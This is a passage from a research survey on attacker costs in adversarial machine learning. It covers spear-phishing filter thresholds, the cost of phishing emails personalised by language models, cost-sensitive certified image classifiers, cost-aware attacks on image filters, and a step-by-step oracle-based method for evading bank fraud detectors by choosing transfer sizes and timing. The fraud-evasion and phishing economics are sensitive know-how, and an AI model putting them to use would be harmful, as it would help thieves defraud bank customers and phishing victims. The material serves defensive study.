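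The benefit of personalised thresholds would have to shrink eventually as the attacker targeted more users. For each simulated user, the targeted damage and the loss from blocked mail are both about ten times the damage from mass mail. If those ratios were exact, the ideal rate fᵀ would be the same for every user, however valuable, and the organisation would have no reason to personalise thresholds against an attacker who could write to all 31. The plots stop at around ten targets. Personalised thresholds help in this experiment because the attacker has to choose which users to target.

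Laszka, Lou and Vorobeychik (2016), in *Multi-Defender Strategic Filtering Against Spear-Phishing Attacks*, studied users who each set their own filtering threshold in their own interest. When the users and the attacker all choose at the same time, there is always exactly one equilibrium, and it is the best outcome for the users as a group. When the users commit first, an equilibrium may not exist, but if one does, it is also the best outcome for the group. In these equilibria, users do not filter too strictly, even though doing so could push the attacker onto their neighbours.

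### An attacker who pays for each attempt

An attacker with months to work doesn't have to choose all the targets in advance. *Optimizing Personalized Email Filtering Thresholds to Mitigate Sequential Spear Phishing Attacks* (Zhao, An and Kiekintveld, 2016) models an attacker who emails one user at a time and decides after each result whether to continue. The attacker wants a credential, such as a password, that several users have access to, and needs only one of them to fall for an email.

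Each attempt on user u costs cᵤ. If the filter blocks the email, the attacker can try again. If it arrives, the user falls for it with probability aᵤ and otherwise becomes suspicious and ignores any later attempts. A user who falls for it gives the attacker the credential with probability kᵤ. With g for the value of the credential, the attacker will write to user u at some point, unless another user yields the credential first, exactly when

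fᵤ·aᵤ·kᵤ·g > cᵤ

This is the condition for positive expected utility, with the probability of success split into three steps.

Because the attacker can keep trying, the miss rate has no effect on the probability of theft once an attack is worthwhile. The probability that the attacker eventually gets the credential is

1 − Π(1 − aᵤkᵤ)

where the product covers every user worth attacking, and fᵤ does not appear in it. Suppose that ten users can reach a password worth $1,000, that a and k are both 0.2 for each of them, and that an attempt costs $4. A delivered email then has an expected gain of $40, so the attacker breaks even at a miss rate of 10%. At 9% there is no attack. At 11% the attacker works through the staff and gets the password with a probability of 34%, and removing the filter entirely would only make this quicker and cheaper. In the earlier game, by contrast, halving a target's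 miss rate always halved the attacker's gain from that target.

The formula assumes that each new email has an independent chance of passing the filter. If the filter keeps recognising the same text, the attacker has to rewrite the message, so trying again takes more effort.

For each user, the organisation must therefore decide whether to filter strictly enough to deter the attack or to accept the attack and set the threshold to suit ordinary mail. Zhao and colleagues turn this into a problem made up of yes-or-no choices, which a computer solved for 70 users in 23 seconds. In their simulations, the resulting thresholds beat both the best uniform threshold and the method of Laszka and colleagues, even when the organisation's estimates of attack costs or of users' susceptibility were off by up to 10%.

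When the probability of a spear-phishing campaign was above one half, the earlier personalised thresholds did worse than the best uniform one. This is probably because they leave a loose filter on users the attacker is expected to skip, and an attacker who can keep attacking doesn't skip them. Zhao and colleagues conclude that predicting the attacker's behaviour may matter more than personalising. The comparison favours their method, since they tested every defence against the attacker assumed in their own, but it shows that personalised thresholds can do worse than a uniform one.

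The attack cost also matters a lot in these simulations. Zhao and colleagues drew it at random between 0 and 2, the credential's value between 10 and 15, and a and k between 0 and 0.5. At the average values, a delivered email has an expected gain of about 0.78 and a cost of 1, so a typical user would not be worth attacking even without a filter.

### The cost of a tailored email

For a long time, most people were safe from tailored attacks because researching each victim took too much work. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), a Microsoft paper, distinguishes attacks that cost almost the same however many people they reach from attacks that take effort for each person. Attackers who use the second kind reach far fewer people, so they need victims of above-average value and a way to recognise them. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example that knowing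 a dog's name may occasionally open a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs costs much more than the information is worth.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that language models will change this by letting attackers tailor attacks to each user, although the researchers consider some of these attacks still too expensive to use widely.

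The best measurement of the cost of tailoring emails comes from *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), in which about 7,700 people were sent test emails as part of a university's security training. For some recipients, a program looked up their address on the web, and language models summarised the results and wrote a message. Producing 4,010 such emails cost about $120, or 3 cents each, with $100 spent on computing and $20 on web searches. People needed nearly 12 hours to write 100 tailored emails by hand.

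Recipients clicked on 24.2% of the emails written by hand, compared with 10.0% of the automated ones and about 4% of generic phishing emails. Only 99 of the emails written by hand arrived, so their rate is less certain than the others.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, found no credible estimate of how often a click earns the attacker money, so they used 2.35%, the median rate at which visitors to commercial websites become customers. They valued the attacker's time at either the average US wage of $34.55 an hour or the global average of $2.25. The table combines these figures with the costs and click rates from the university. The probability of success is 2.35% of the click rate, and the break-even gain is the cost of an email divided by that probability.

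| | By hand, US wage | By hand, global average wage | By language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per email | $4.15 | $0.27 | $0.03 |
| Probability of success | 0.57% | 0.57% | 0.24% |
| Break-even gain | $729 | $47 | $13 |

For an attacker who could earn a US wage, it has become profitable to send tailored emails to recipients worth between $13 and $729. For an attacker on the global average wage, the newly profitable range is only $13 to $47, because the labour was already cheap. Heiding and colleagues put the average gain from a successful phishing attack at $136, which is within the range for the US wage but above the range for the global average wage.

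Attackers may still write emails by hand to the most valuable recipients. At the US wage, the higher click rate justifies the extra cost for anyone worth more than about $1,230, if the attacker has the time; writing to all 4,010 people by hand would take about 480 hours. Attackers could already send generic phishing emails to low-value recipients for almost nothing, and tailoring emails with a language model is more profitable only for people worth more than about $21. The main change is for the people in between, who used to get generic emails and can now expect tailored ones.

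The conversion rate is the least reliable number in this calculation. Heiding and colleagues also tried the lowest and highest rates for any industry. The break-even gain for automated emails would be $50 at the lowest rate, 0.6%, and $3.80 at the highest, 7.9%. The break-even gain for emails written by hand would change in the same proportion, so at the US wage it would remain about 57 times as high as for automated emails.

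Heiding and colleagues' own experiment suggests an even larger gap. Their automated emails cost about 4 cents each, plus a cent for web domains, while researching and writing one by hand took about 34 minutes. Recipients clicked on 54% of each kind. At the US wage, automation would lower the break-even gain from about $1,520 to about $4. But the experiment split only 101 people among four groups, and they had signed up expecting targeted marketing emails, so the university's click rates are a better guide.

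These costs also exclude building the system, which Heiding and colleagues estimate took 260 hours of work, worth $16,120. At the global average wage, an attacker would need about 9,900 targets to recover that amount at the median conversion rate, or about 45,900 at the lowest rate.

### Filter thresholds when messages are cheap

The attacker is assumed to email only a few users because similar emails are easy to spot. A language model weakens this assumption because it can make every email different. At the university, the commercial spam filter flagged one of the 3,949 emails it saw in the study, although a filter that looked for the sender names would have detected the campaign. The more users the attacker can target, the less equalising matters, because there are fewer other users to whom a stricter filter could divert the attacker. The organisation then has to protect each user according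 to the damage an attack on that user would cause.

Deterrence also becomes harder. In the example with the $1,000 password, an attempt cost $4, and a miss rate below 10% prevented the attack. If an attempt costs 3 cents, and recipients fall for automated emails less often by the ratio measured at the university, the miss rate has to be below about 0.18%. With the filter from the two-user example, the organisation would have to block all legitimate mail to achieve that. This assumes that writing is the attacker's only expense. An attacker who also has to develop new malware won't save much by writing cheaper emails.

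A better classifier would help, because the break-even gain is inversely proportional to the miss rate. If a filter misses one automated email in a hundred, the attacker needs recipients worth about $1,280 instead of $13. Heiding and colleagues found that the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when asked whether emails were suspicious, caught 97.25% of 363 malicious ones, including all 301 written by language models. Screening costs between 0.3 and 0.9 cents per email, depending on the model. That is less than the attacker pays per message, but the organisation has to screen all its mail. Claude flagged none of the legitimate emails, but there were only 18 of them, and a model that wrongly flags 10% of legitimate emails would still flag none of 18 about 15% of the time.

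## Image classifiers, where some errors do more harm than others

Standard attacks and defences for images count every error equally, but a car that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign is usually in more danger than one that makes the opposite mistake. In *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and Evans (2018) let the defender specify the harm of each kind of error in a cost matrix, C. The entry C_jk is the harm done when an attacker gets the classifier to label an image of class j as class k.

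"Cost" here means harm to the defender, whereas the attack cost is what the attacker spends. Research on image classifiers uses the word in both senses. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025), for example, it means what the adversary pays to alter the data. The usual distance limit is then the special case in which changes up to ε are free and larger ones are infinitely expensive:

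c(x, x′) = 0 if the distance is at most ε, and ∞ otherwise

Zhang and Evans assume an attacker of this kind. Their matrix changes which errors the defender tries hardest to prevent, but the attacker still has the same budget for every image.

### A matrix for three traffic signs

Suppose a car's classifier has to recognise three signs: stop, a speed limit of 30 and a speed limit of 80. The harms in this example are invented.

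| True sign | Label: stop | Label: 30 | Label: 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 30 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| 80 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

A car that mistakes an 80 sign for a stop sign may brake on a fast road, so the error has a harm of 5. A car that mistakes the 80 sign for a 30 sign arrives late, which this defender is willing to ignore.

The defender now compares two classifiers, one with uniform training and one trained with the matrix, on 100 signs of each type. For each sign and each wrong label, the defender looks for a certificate, a proof that no change within the distance ε can produce that label. The next table shows how many signs lack a certificate.

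| Error | Harm | No certificate after uniform training | No certificate after matrix training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop → 80 | 100 | 4 | 1 |
| Stop → 30 | 50 | 6 | 2 |
| 30 → 80 | 20 | 12 | 5 |
| 80 → stop | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| 30 → stop | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| 80 → 30 | 0 | 12 | 25 |

The robust cost is the total harm of the errors that the defender can't rule out, divided by the number of images in classes where at least one error is harmful. Here that includes all 300 signs:

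uniform: (400 + 300 + 240 + 20 + 6 + 0) / 300 = 3.22

matrix: (100 + 100 + 100 + 50 + 20 + 0) / 300 = 1.23

The robust cost falls by more than half, even though the number of possible errors rises from 44 to 63.

A defender who only wants to mark errors as harmful or harmless can fill the matrix with ones and zeros. Zhang and Evans then use the cost-sensitive robust error, which is the share of images that lack a certificate against at least one harmful error, again counting only classes where some error is harmful. If only the first three errors in the table matter, the 80 signs are not counted. Of the other 200 signs, 22 lack a certificate after uniform training and 8 after matrix training, assuming that no stop sign appears in two rows, so the cost-sensitive robust error falls from 11% to 4%.

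The robust cost overstates the danger in two ways. A stop sign with no certificate against either speed limit adds 150 to the total, but the classifier can give it only one label at a time, and the worse of the two has a harm of 100. A certificate can also be missing because the proof failed, even though no attack exists.

### How the matrix enters certified training

Zhang and Evans adapted a method that Wong and Kolter published in 2018. The network computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. For each wrong class k, the method computes J_k(x), a lower bound on the true class's score minus k's score under any change to the input x within ε. If J_k(x) is positive, no permitted change can produce the label k.

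The exact minimum is too slow to compute because each unit in the network has a kink at zero: it passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Wong and Kolter replace the kink with a slightly larger region that has straight edges. This turns the problem into a linear program, which is much easier to solve, but the region includes outputs that no real image could produce. J_k(x) can therefore be negative even when the attacker cannot get the label k.

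The training minimises

average loss on unaltered images + α · Σⱼ (1/Nⱼ) · Σₓ log( 1 + Σₖ C_jk · exp(−J_k(x)) )

where the sum over x covers the Nⱼ images of class j, and α sets the weight of robustness relative to ordinary accuracy. An error with zero harm drops out of the formula, so the network doesn't have to resist it.

The effect of a larger harm is easiest to see when a class has only one harmful error. In that case

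C · exp(−J) = exp( −(J − ln C) )

so raising the harm from 1 to 100 has the same effect as reducing the score gap by 4.6. The training keeps widening the gap for a dangerous error long after it would have stopped bothering with a minor one. But if J is very negative, the penalty is roughly ln C − J, and widening the gap by one unit reduces it by one unit whatever the harm. The matrix therefore makes the training demand a larger safety gap for a dangerous error, without making it work a hundred times harder on a stop sign that it is far from being able to certify.

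### Results on digits and small photographs

Zhang and Evans compared their training with Wong and Kolter's uniform version on two standard datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). On MNIST, the uniform classifier got 3.39% of digits wrong and failed to certify 13.80% against all errors. About 10% of nines had no certificate against being labelled 4, but only 0.26% of ones had no certificate against being labelled 9.

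The first six rows below give the cost-sensitive robust error, and the last three the robust cost.

| Data and harmful errors | Uniform training | Matrix training | Images misclassified without an attack (uniform, matrix) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 → 9 | 10.08% | 1.02% | 3.39%, 3.00% |
| MNIST, any other digit → 1 | 2.23% | 0.14% | 3.39%, 3.29% |
| MNIST, 8 → any other digit | 22.28% | 5.75% | 3.39%, 3.37% |
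| MNIST, odd digit → any other digit | 14.45% | 9.97% | 3.39%, 3.30% |
| CIFAR-10, frog → bird | 19.90% | 1.20% | 31.80%, 27.88% |
| CIFAR-10, dog → any other class | 57.20% | 28.90% | 31.80%, 30.69% |
| MNIST, smaller digit → larger | 2.245 | 0.947 | 3.39%, 3.47% |
| MNIST, larger digit → smaller | 3.344 | 1.549 | 3.39%, 3.13% |
| CIFAR-10, vehicle → any other class | 4.183 | 3.095 | 31.80%, 26.19% |

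The robust cost on MNIST counts the harm of an error as the square of the difference between the true digit and the predicted one. On CIFAR-10, it counts mistaking a vehicle for an animal as ten times as harmful as mistaking it for another kind of vehicle.

Matrix training helped most when few errors were harmful. When only one of the 90 possible errors was harmful, it reduced the cost-sensitive robust error on MNIST by up to 90%. When half were harmful, the reduction was about 30%. This would be expected if the benefit comes from neglecting harmless errors, since there are fewer of those when more errors are harmful.

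The gains in ordinary accuracy are less convincing. Zhang and Evans's formula has a separate term for accuracy, and they tuned α for each task, whereas the uniform classifier was trained on the robust loss alone. A uniform defence with the same accuracy term and tuning might also have misclassified fewer photographs. Zhang and Evans acknowledge that neither dataset has an obvious matrix for a real security problem, and that their method works only for small networks and simple attacks.

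### Certificates for larger images

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, extended the idea to larger images by using a different kind of certificate. In randomised smoothing, the defender makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. If the correct label has a share p of the copies and the runner-up has a share q, no change smaller than

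r = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q) ]

can alter the result. The amount of noise is σ, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and about 98% becomes 2. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. The certificate depends only on the labels of the noisy copies, so it works for a network of any size.

An ordinary certificate has to rule out the runner-up even if that error is harmless. Xin and colleagues instead take q to be the share of the most common harmful label. Suppose that σ is 0.5 and that the classifier labels 70% of the noisy copies of a 30 sign correctly, 25% as stop and 5% as 80. The ordinary certificate has a radius of

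0.25 × (0.52 + 0.67) = 0.30

If only the label 80 is harmful, the radius becomes

0.25 × (0.52 + 1.64) = 0.54

A defender who needs a radius of 0.5 now has one without changing the classifier, but an attacker may still be able to turn the sign into a stop sign. In practice the defender must estimate the shares from a limited number of copies, so Xin and colleagues use a cautious estimate of each, and the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

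They also train the network to increase these radii. Training raises each radius towards a threshold, which is higher for images with harmful errors than for the rest, and multiplies the penalty for each harmful error by that error's entry in the matrix. An error that does a hundred times the harm therefore gets a hundred times the weight in this formula.

The next table gives the share of sensitive-class images that each method certified at a radius of 0.5. "Reweighting" means giving the sensitive images more weight in an existing training method. Each column shows the best result from several methods, except the last two, which show Xin and colleagues' own training and overall accuracy.

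| Data and harmful errors | Uniform | Reweighting | Xin and colleagues | Overall accuracy (uniform, Xin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cat → any other class | 27.3% | 53.5% | 54.8% | 65.9%, 67.5% |
| CIFAR-10, cat → dog | 58.0% | 80.4% | 92.4% | 65.7%, 67.3% |
| Imagenette, petrol pump → any other class | 64.6% | 73.3% | 81.1% | 80.3%, 79.6% |
| Skin lesions, malignant → benign | 21.1% | 21.7% | 34.4% | 82.7%, 83.2% |
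| ImageNet, street sign → any other class | 70% | 78% | 84% | 57.1%, 53.4% |
| ImageNet, traffic light → any other class | 67% | 78% | 76% | 57.1%, 53.6% |

ImageNet is a much harder test than those Zhang and Evans could run, because it has 1,000 classes and its images are typically 224 pixels wide, compared with 32 for CIFAR-10. The improvement on ImageNet came with a loss of between three and four points of overall accuracy. It is also less certain than it looks in percentages, because the validation set has only 50 images per class, so the 14-point gain on street signs amounts to seven images.

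When every error on cats was harmful, simple reweighting achieved almost all of the improvement that the special training did. The special training had a clearer advantage when only one kind of error mattered, such as mistaking a cat for a dog, because reweighting the cats also trains the classifier against harmless errors. In a separate test on that pair, at a radius of 0.25, Zhang and Evans's method certified 92.4% of cats and the newer method certified 93.5%, but the newer classifier was right on 80.9% of all images, compared with 61.2% for the older one.

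For the skin lesions, Xin and colleagues treated missing a malignant lesion as ten times as harmful as a false alarm. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because only about a sixth of the images show malignant lesions, so a classifier that called everything benign would be about as accurate as any in the table. Without an attack, their classifier still missed more than half of the malignant lesions, but it detected 41.3% of them, compared with 25.0% for the best uniform method. It did this without raising more false alarms per detection, since the share of alarms that were correct also rose slightly, from 50% to 52%.

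A classifier can miss fewer cats by labelling more animals as cats. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the new training cut errors on cats from 40.1% to 11.1%, compared with a uniform method, but the share of dogs misclassified as cats rose from 13.6% to 44.3%. Xin and colleagues consider this acceptable under a matrix that assigns no harm to errors on dogs. In a car, the same effect could make the classifier report stop signs where there are none. To avoid that, a defender must include the harm of unnecessary braking in the matrix, as the entries of 1 and 5 do in the traffic-sign example.

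### The same weight for every stop sign

A cost matrix assigns the same cost to a given misclassification for every image in a class. If a stop sign at a railway crossing and one in an empty car park are both misclassified as speed-limit-80 signs, each adds 100 to the robust cost. That figure may be correct as an average for the class but far too low for the crossing and far too high for the car park.

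The MNIST experiment with squared differences has the same limitation. Zhang and Evans say that a cheque forger loosely inspired it. Changing a 1 to a 9 has a harm of 64 in their matrix wherever the digit appears on the cheque, but the change is worth $8 to the forger in the ones place and $8,000 in the thousands place.

The problem would be worse for a fraud detector. It has only two classes, so a single entry would have to cover every fraudulent payment that passes as honest, whether it was for $15 or $2,000. The defender could split fraud into several classes by amount, but might not be able to split stop signs by the harm an error would do, because a photograph of a stop sign may not show whether there is a railway behind it.

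The defender could also weight each image separately in the training formula, which already sums the penalty image by image. This would still differ from a budget based on the attacker's gain. A larger weight gives more priority in training to resisting changes up to ε, but an attacker willing to put more effort into a valuable image may make changes larger than ε.

### Training radii that follow the decision boundary

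Some image defences train with a different perturbation radius for each input, but they choose the radius to improve accuracy. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) point out in *Instance adaptive adversarial training* that a uniform radius can be too large for some images. The permitted changes may make a picture of a bird look like a deer, and a classifier trained to call it a bird anyway will then misclassify some real deer.

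Balaji and colleagues start with the same radius for every image. After a warm-up period, they attack each image repeatedly during training, raising its radius by a small step when the attack fails and lowering it when the attack succeeds. Clear images end up with larger radii than ambiguous ones.

On CIFAR-10, this raised the accuracy of one network on unaltered images from 83.2% to 87.3%, while its accuracy under a strong attack fell only from 42.4% to 41.2%. On ImageNet, the result depended on how much the attacker could change each pixel, measured on a scale of 255 brightness levels.

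| Largest change to a pixel | Accuracy with a uniform radius | Accuracy with adaptive radii |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 62.7% |
| 4 | 50.9% | 61.5% |
| 8 | 49.1% | 54.6% |
| 12 | 44.7% | 39.9% |
| 16 | 35.8% | 22.7% |

The adaptive radii gave a better defence when the attacker could make only small changes to an image, and a worse one when the attacker could make large changes. This trade-off is good if every image is equally valuable and small attacks are the main concern. But an attacker who has a valuable target and can make large changes would prefer to face the adaptive defence.

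Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, take a related approach called max-margin adversarial training. Their "margin" is the distance from an input to the decision boundary, where the classifier's label changes, and has nothing to do with the attacker's smallest acceptable profit, τ. The training minimises

Σ max(0, d_max − d(x)) over correctly classified inputs + β · (ordinary loss on the others)

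where d(x) is the distance to the boundary and d_max is a cap. For each correctly classified input, Ding and colleagues find the shortest change that fools the classifier and train at that point, which pushes the boundary away. The training radius is therefore the input's current distance from the boundary, and it grows as the training succeeds. Once the distance reaches the cap, the training leaves that input alone.

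This method works on inputs near the boundary, but it gives an extra unit of distance the same weight for every input below the cap. If one input is hard to move away from the boundary and another is easy, the training can do well by moving the easy one, even if the hard one is worth a thousand times more. It may not protect either input as well as intended. According to *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024), max-margin training did not improve on ordinary adversarial training against the strongest attacks.

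When inputs differ in value, setting each radius by the input's distance from the decision boundary can be almost the reverse of what a defender needs. A faded stop sign at a railway crossing is close to the boundary, so it gets a smaller radius than a clean one in a car park, even though misreading it could do more harm. Similarly, a $2,000 fraud that looks like an honest purchase would get little protection.

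Giving ambiguous inputs large radii is also risky. In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split each training batch of 128 images into 32 groups by how confident the network was in the correct label. Cutting the budget of the lowest-confidence group from 8 brightness levels to 4 raised accuracy by 1.06 points on unaltered images and by 0.47 points under a standard attack. Raising the budget to 12 for low-confidence groups could make the training collapse, leaving a network that resisted the attack used in training but not others. Their final method gives each image a budget between 4 and 12, with the smallest budgets for the images on which the network is least confident.

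These experiments used a fast form of training that computes each attack in a single step and is known to collapse in this way, so slower training may be less prone to it. Still, each group contained only four images. If a few valuable inputs are also ambiguous, a defender who insists on large budgets for them could weaken protection for all the others.

### When flagged attempts cost more

Kireev and colleagues' thief and Lowd and Meek's spammer could test altered inputs for free. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, consider attempts that have different prices. Their main example is a filter for explicit images on a social network, where a flagged picture can get the attacker's account suspended but a picture that passes uses up only part of the daily posting limit. They measure the total as

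total cost = N_flagged · c* + N_passed

where c* is the cost of a flagged attempt relative to one that passes. Most earlier attacks on such filters treated all attempts as equally costly, which means setting c* to 1. Others tried only to avoid flags, as if c* were infinite and attempts that passed were free.

Salmani and colleagues use the social network X to show how both assumptions can fail. They report that an account can make 2,400 posts a day and that X suspends it after about five to ten violations. With a limit of ten, an attacker who gets flagged half the time loses the account after about 20 posts. An attack designed to avoid flags might need only 100 flagged attempts but about a million unflagged ones. If the attacker opens a new account instead of waiting for the next day, the flagged attempts use up 10 accounts and the unflagged ones reach the daily limit on about 417.

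These limits also imply that c* is 240, because a flagged attempt uses up a tenth of an account and one that passes uses up 1/2,400. Salmani and colleagues found that attacks designed for the actual ratio needed fewer attempts, counting each flagged one c* times, and smaller changes to the image than earlier attacks, with improvements of up to 40% in some settings.

Adding the cost of the search to the attacker's utility gives

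u = g(x) − c(x, x′) − a · (N_flagged/10 + N_passed/2,400)

where a is the price of an account. At an invented price of $1, the attack that avoids flags costs about $427 in accounts, so it is not worth making for a picture that would earn $100. If the attacker can reuse the altered picture a thousand times, the search costs only 43 cents per use.

The network's owner can raise this cost without changing the classifier. Suspending accounts after five violations instead of ten would raise the cost of that attack only from $427 to $437, because most of its attempts pass. Halving the daily posting limit would raise it to about $843. Against an attacker who gets flagged half the time, the stricter suspension rule would work much better, because the attacker would lose each account after about 10 posts instead of 20. Both rules also affect honest users, including people whose holiday photographs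 the filter mistakes for explicit images.

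## Bank transfers, where the thief chooses the amount

A thief who gets into someone's bank account decides how much to take, whereas in the cases so far the gain was fixed for each input. The amount transferred is both the thief's gain and one of the features the bank uses to judge the transfer. In Naveiro and colleagues' motivating example, fraudsters who find that huge transactions are more likely to be detected may start making smaller ones more often.

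If a transfer of amount a gets through with probability p(a), and each attempt costs c, the expected utility is

p(a)·a − c

A larger transfer brings in more but may be likelier to fail. At the best amount, the two effects cancel out:

p(a) + a·p′(a) = 0

where p′(a) is the change in the probability per extra euro. The cost has dropped out, because an attempt costs the same whatever its size. It matters again when the thief can make several transfers.

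### Splitting €8,000

Suppose a thief controls an account holding €8,000, and the bank approves a transfer of €a with probability 1 − a/10,000. A €1,000 transfer has a 90% chance of approval, and an €8,000 transfer has a 20% chance. The thief pays €50 per attempt, perhaps to a money mule, someone who lets criminals receive money through their account.

If the thief can make only one transfer, the best amount is €5,000, which has an expected utility of €2,450. Sending all €8,000 at once has an expected utility of only €1,550. But if the thief can split a total of S into equal transfers of a, the expected utility is

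S·(1 − a/10,000) − c·S/a

Smaller transfers are more likely to pass, but the thief has to pay for more of them. The best size is

a = √(10,000·c)

or about €707 when an attempt costs €50. The nearest even split of €8,000 is eleven transfers of about €727, with an expected utility of €6,868, more than four times that of the single €8,000 transfer. If each attempt cost €200, the best size would double to about €1,414.

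This assumes that the bank judges every transfer separately and lets the thief continue after it stops one. The table also covers two obvious precautions. In the third column, the bank freezes the account the first time it stops a transfer. In the last column, it also applies its formula to the running total, so the eighth transfer of €1,000 is as suspicious as a single transfer of €8,000.

| Transfers | Each judged separately | Account frozen after the first stop | Frozen, and judged by running total |
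|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × €8,000 | €1,550 | €1,550 | €1,550 |
| 2 × €4,000 | €4,700 | €3,760 | €2,800 |
| 4 × €2,000 | €6,200 | €4,576 | €2,897 |
| 8 × €1,000 | €6,800 | €4,841 | €2,477 |
| 16 × €500 | €6,800 | €4,759 | €1,882 |

The thief still does better by splitting the money than by making a single transfer of €8,000, but the precautions more than halve the thief's best result. They also make very small transfers less attractive, because each one risks losing the account.

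### Simulated thefts from real accounts

Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020), in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, measured how much such a thief might steal. They used about a million real transfers made through one banking group in 2012–13 and 2014–15, with any frauds removed. To train the detectors, they added artificial frauds designed with the bank's experts. They tested six detectors, including Banksealer, which the bank was using at the time. Each flagged the most suspicious 1% of transfers, about as many as the bank's staff could check.

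The simulated thief has malware on the victim's device and can see a month of past transfers. The thief also trains a separate fraud detector, which Carminati and colleagues call an oracle, to predict what the bank will flag. The attack then has four steps:

1. Choose an amount.
2. List possible times for the transfer. The bank's features count and add up transfers over periods such as an hour, a day, a week or a month, so the thief tries moments just after such a period begins or ends.
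3. Run each candidate through the oracle, together with the victim's past transfers, and discard it if the oracle labels it a fraud.
4. Send the rest.

The oracle's accuracy depends on what the thief knows. A black-box thief has only an old set of transfers, while a better-informed one has the data the bank used to train its detector. A grey-box thief knows how the bank computes its features, but doesn't have its data or algorithm. A white-box thief can use an exact copy of the detector as the oracle.

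Carminati and colleagues compared three plans rather than searching for the best amount: 20 transfers of €2,500 from each victim, 10 of €10,000, or 5 of €15,000. Each plan consists of 1,600 transfers, so the totals are €4 million, €16 million and €24 million, although they describe the totals as equal. The number of victims also differs, at 80, 160 and 320. Dividing the money stolen by the number of victims gives a fairer comparison, especially if hijacked accounts are hard to obtain.

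The next table does this for the black-box thief. The percentages show how often the bank detected the attack on a victim.

| Detector | 20 × €2,500 | 10 × €10,000 | 5 × €15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | €8,131 (93%) | €17,016 (84%) | €25,255 (68%) |
| Neural network | €19,816 (44%) | €39,730 (27%) | €43,609 (22%) |
| XGBoost | €15,822 (69%) | €31,922 (49%) | €41,811 (26%) |
| Logistic regression | €29,124 (0%) | €49,180 (1%) | €50,604 (5%) |
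| Active learning | €4,244 (100%) | €14,565 (83%) | €36,796 (36%) |
| Banksealer | €26,807 (6%) | €35,735 (20%) | €36,476 (26%) |

Splitting did badly here. The €15,000 plan took the most from each victim whichever detector the bank used, and with four of the six detectors it was also the least likely to be noticed.

One reason is that larger transfers were hardly more likely to be stopped. Against the random forest, 63% of the €2,500 transfers passed, 60% of the €10,000 ones and 62% of the €15,000 ones. Only Banksealer let clearly fewer through as the amount rose, with the share falling from 95% to 81% and then to 75%. These figures cover only transfers that the oracle had already approved, so the amount may matter more than they show.

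The other reason is probably that a thief had to stop once detected. Against the random forest, the thief sent about 936 transfers of €2,500, and the 63% that passed would be worth about €1.47 million. Carminati and colleagues report only €650,507 stolen. They don't explain the gap, but it would make sense if they didn't count transfers made after the first detection. In that case, a thief with 20 transfers to make would lose more from an early detection than one with five.

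Carminati and colleagues conclude that the €15,000 plan is also best for the grey-box thief and the thief with the bank's training data. Both thieves took the most in total with that plan, but the thief with the training data took more per victim with the €10,000 plan against every detector except active learning.

Small transfers did earn the thief the most in one case, a white-box attack on Banksealer. The thief took €48,650 per victim with €2,500 transfers, €22,000 with €10,000 transfers and €16,500 with €15,000 transfers. The oracle, here a copy of Banksealer, approved 97% of the smallest transfers but only 22% of the larger ones. A white-box thief took the most from the random forest's customers with €10,000 transfers, which yielded €31,117 per victim.

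The grey-box thief's partial knowledge of the system helped surprisingly little. Between 85% and 93% of its transfers got past the neural network, compared with 85% to 89% of the black-box thief's. The white-box thief was never caught, but only by giving up many planned transfers.

Carminati and colleagues think the black-box attack is too risky to be attractive against a random forest, since the bank detects it for at least 68% of victims and the thief may then be prosecuted. If the thief keeps whatever got through, the €15,000 plan is profitable unless the penalty for each detection exceeds about €37,000, and the €2,500 plan is profitable unless it exceeds about €8,700. The penalty needed to deter the thief is about four times as high for the €15,000 plan, although the detection rates of 68% and 93% look fairly similar.

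Real banks may do better than these detectors. The study had data from only one bank, and Carminati and colleagues point out that banks have more data and can retrain their models regularly. The researchers also kept the Banksealer settings chosen by the bank's analysts, and it caught only 11.5% of the artificial frauds even when nobody was trying to evade it.

### When training assumes the wrong amount

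Training by gain sets each payment's budget from its recorded amount, which is a problem if the thief can change that amount. In an appendix, Kireev and colleagues repeat their card experiment with a thief who can alter the amount as well as the device, email address and card. Adding $1 to the payment costs the thief $1.

Against undefended detectors, the results were much the same as before. The price of changing the amount helps to explain this. If the thief adds Δ dollars, the utility becomes

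(g + Δ) − (c + Δ) = g − c

so the thief gains nothing by asking for more money. Changing the amount is useful only if it helps to fool the detector. A thief in control of a bank account doesn't normally have to pay €1,000 to transfer an extra €1,000, so this is a mild test of what happens when the attacker chooses the gain.

When the thief could choose the amount, detectors trained by gain always resisted better than undefended ones, but stricter training no longer reliably gave better protection. Some detectors trained with a high margin, which protects fewer payments, were harder to evade than others trained with a low one. Uniform training showed the same pattern as when the amount was fixed. Kireev and colleagues suggest that training by gain suffered because it had assumed a fixed amount.

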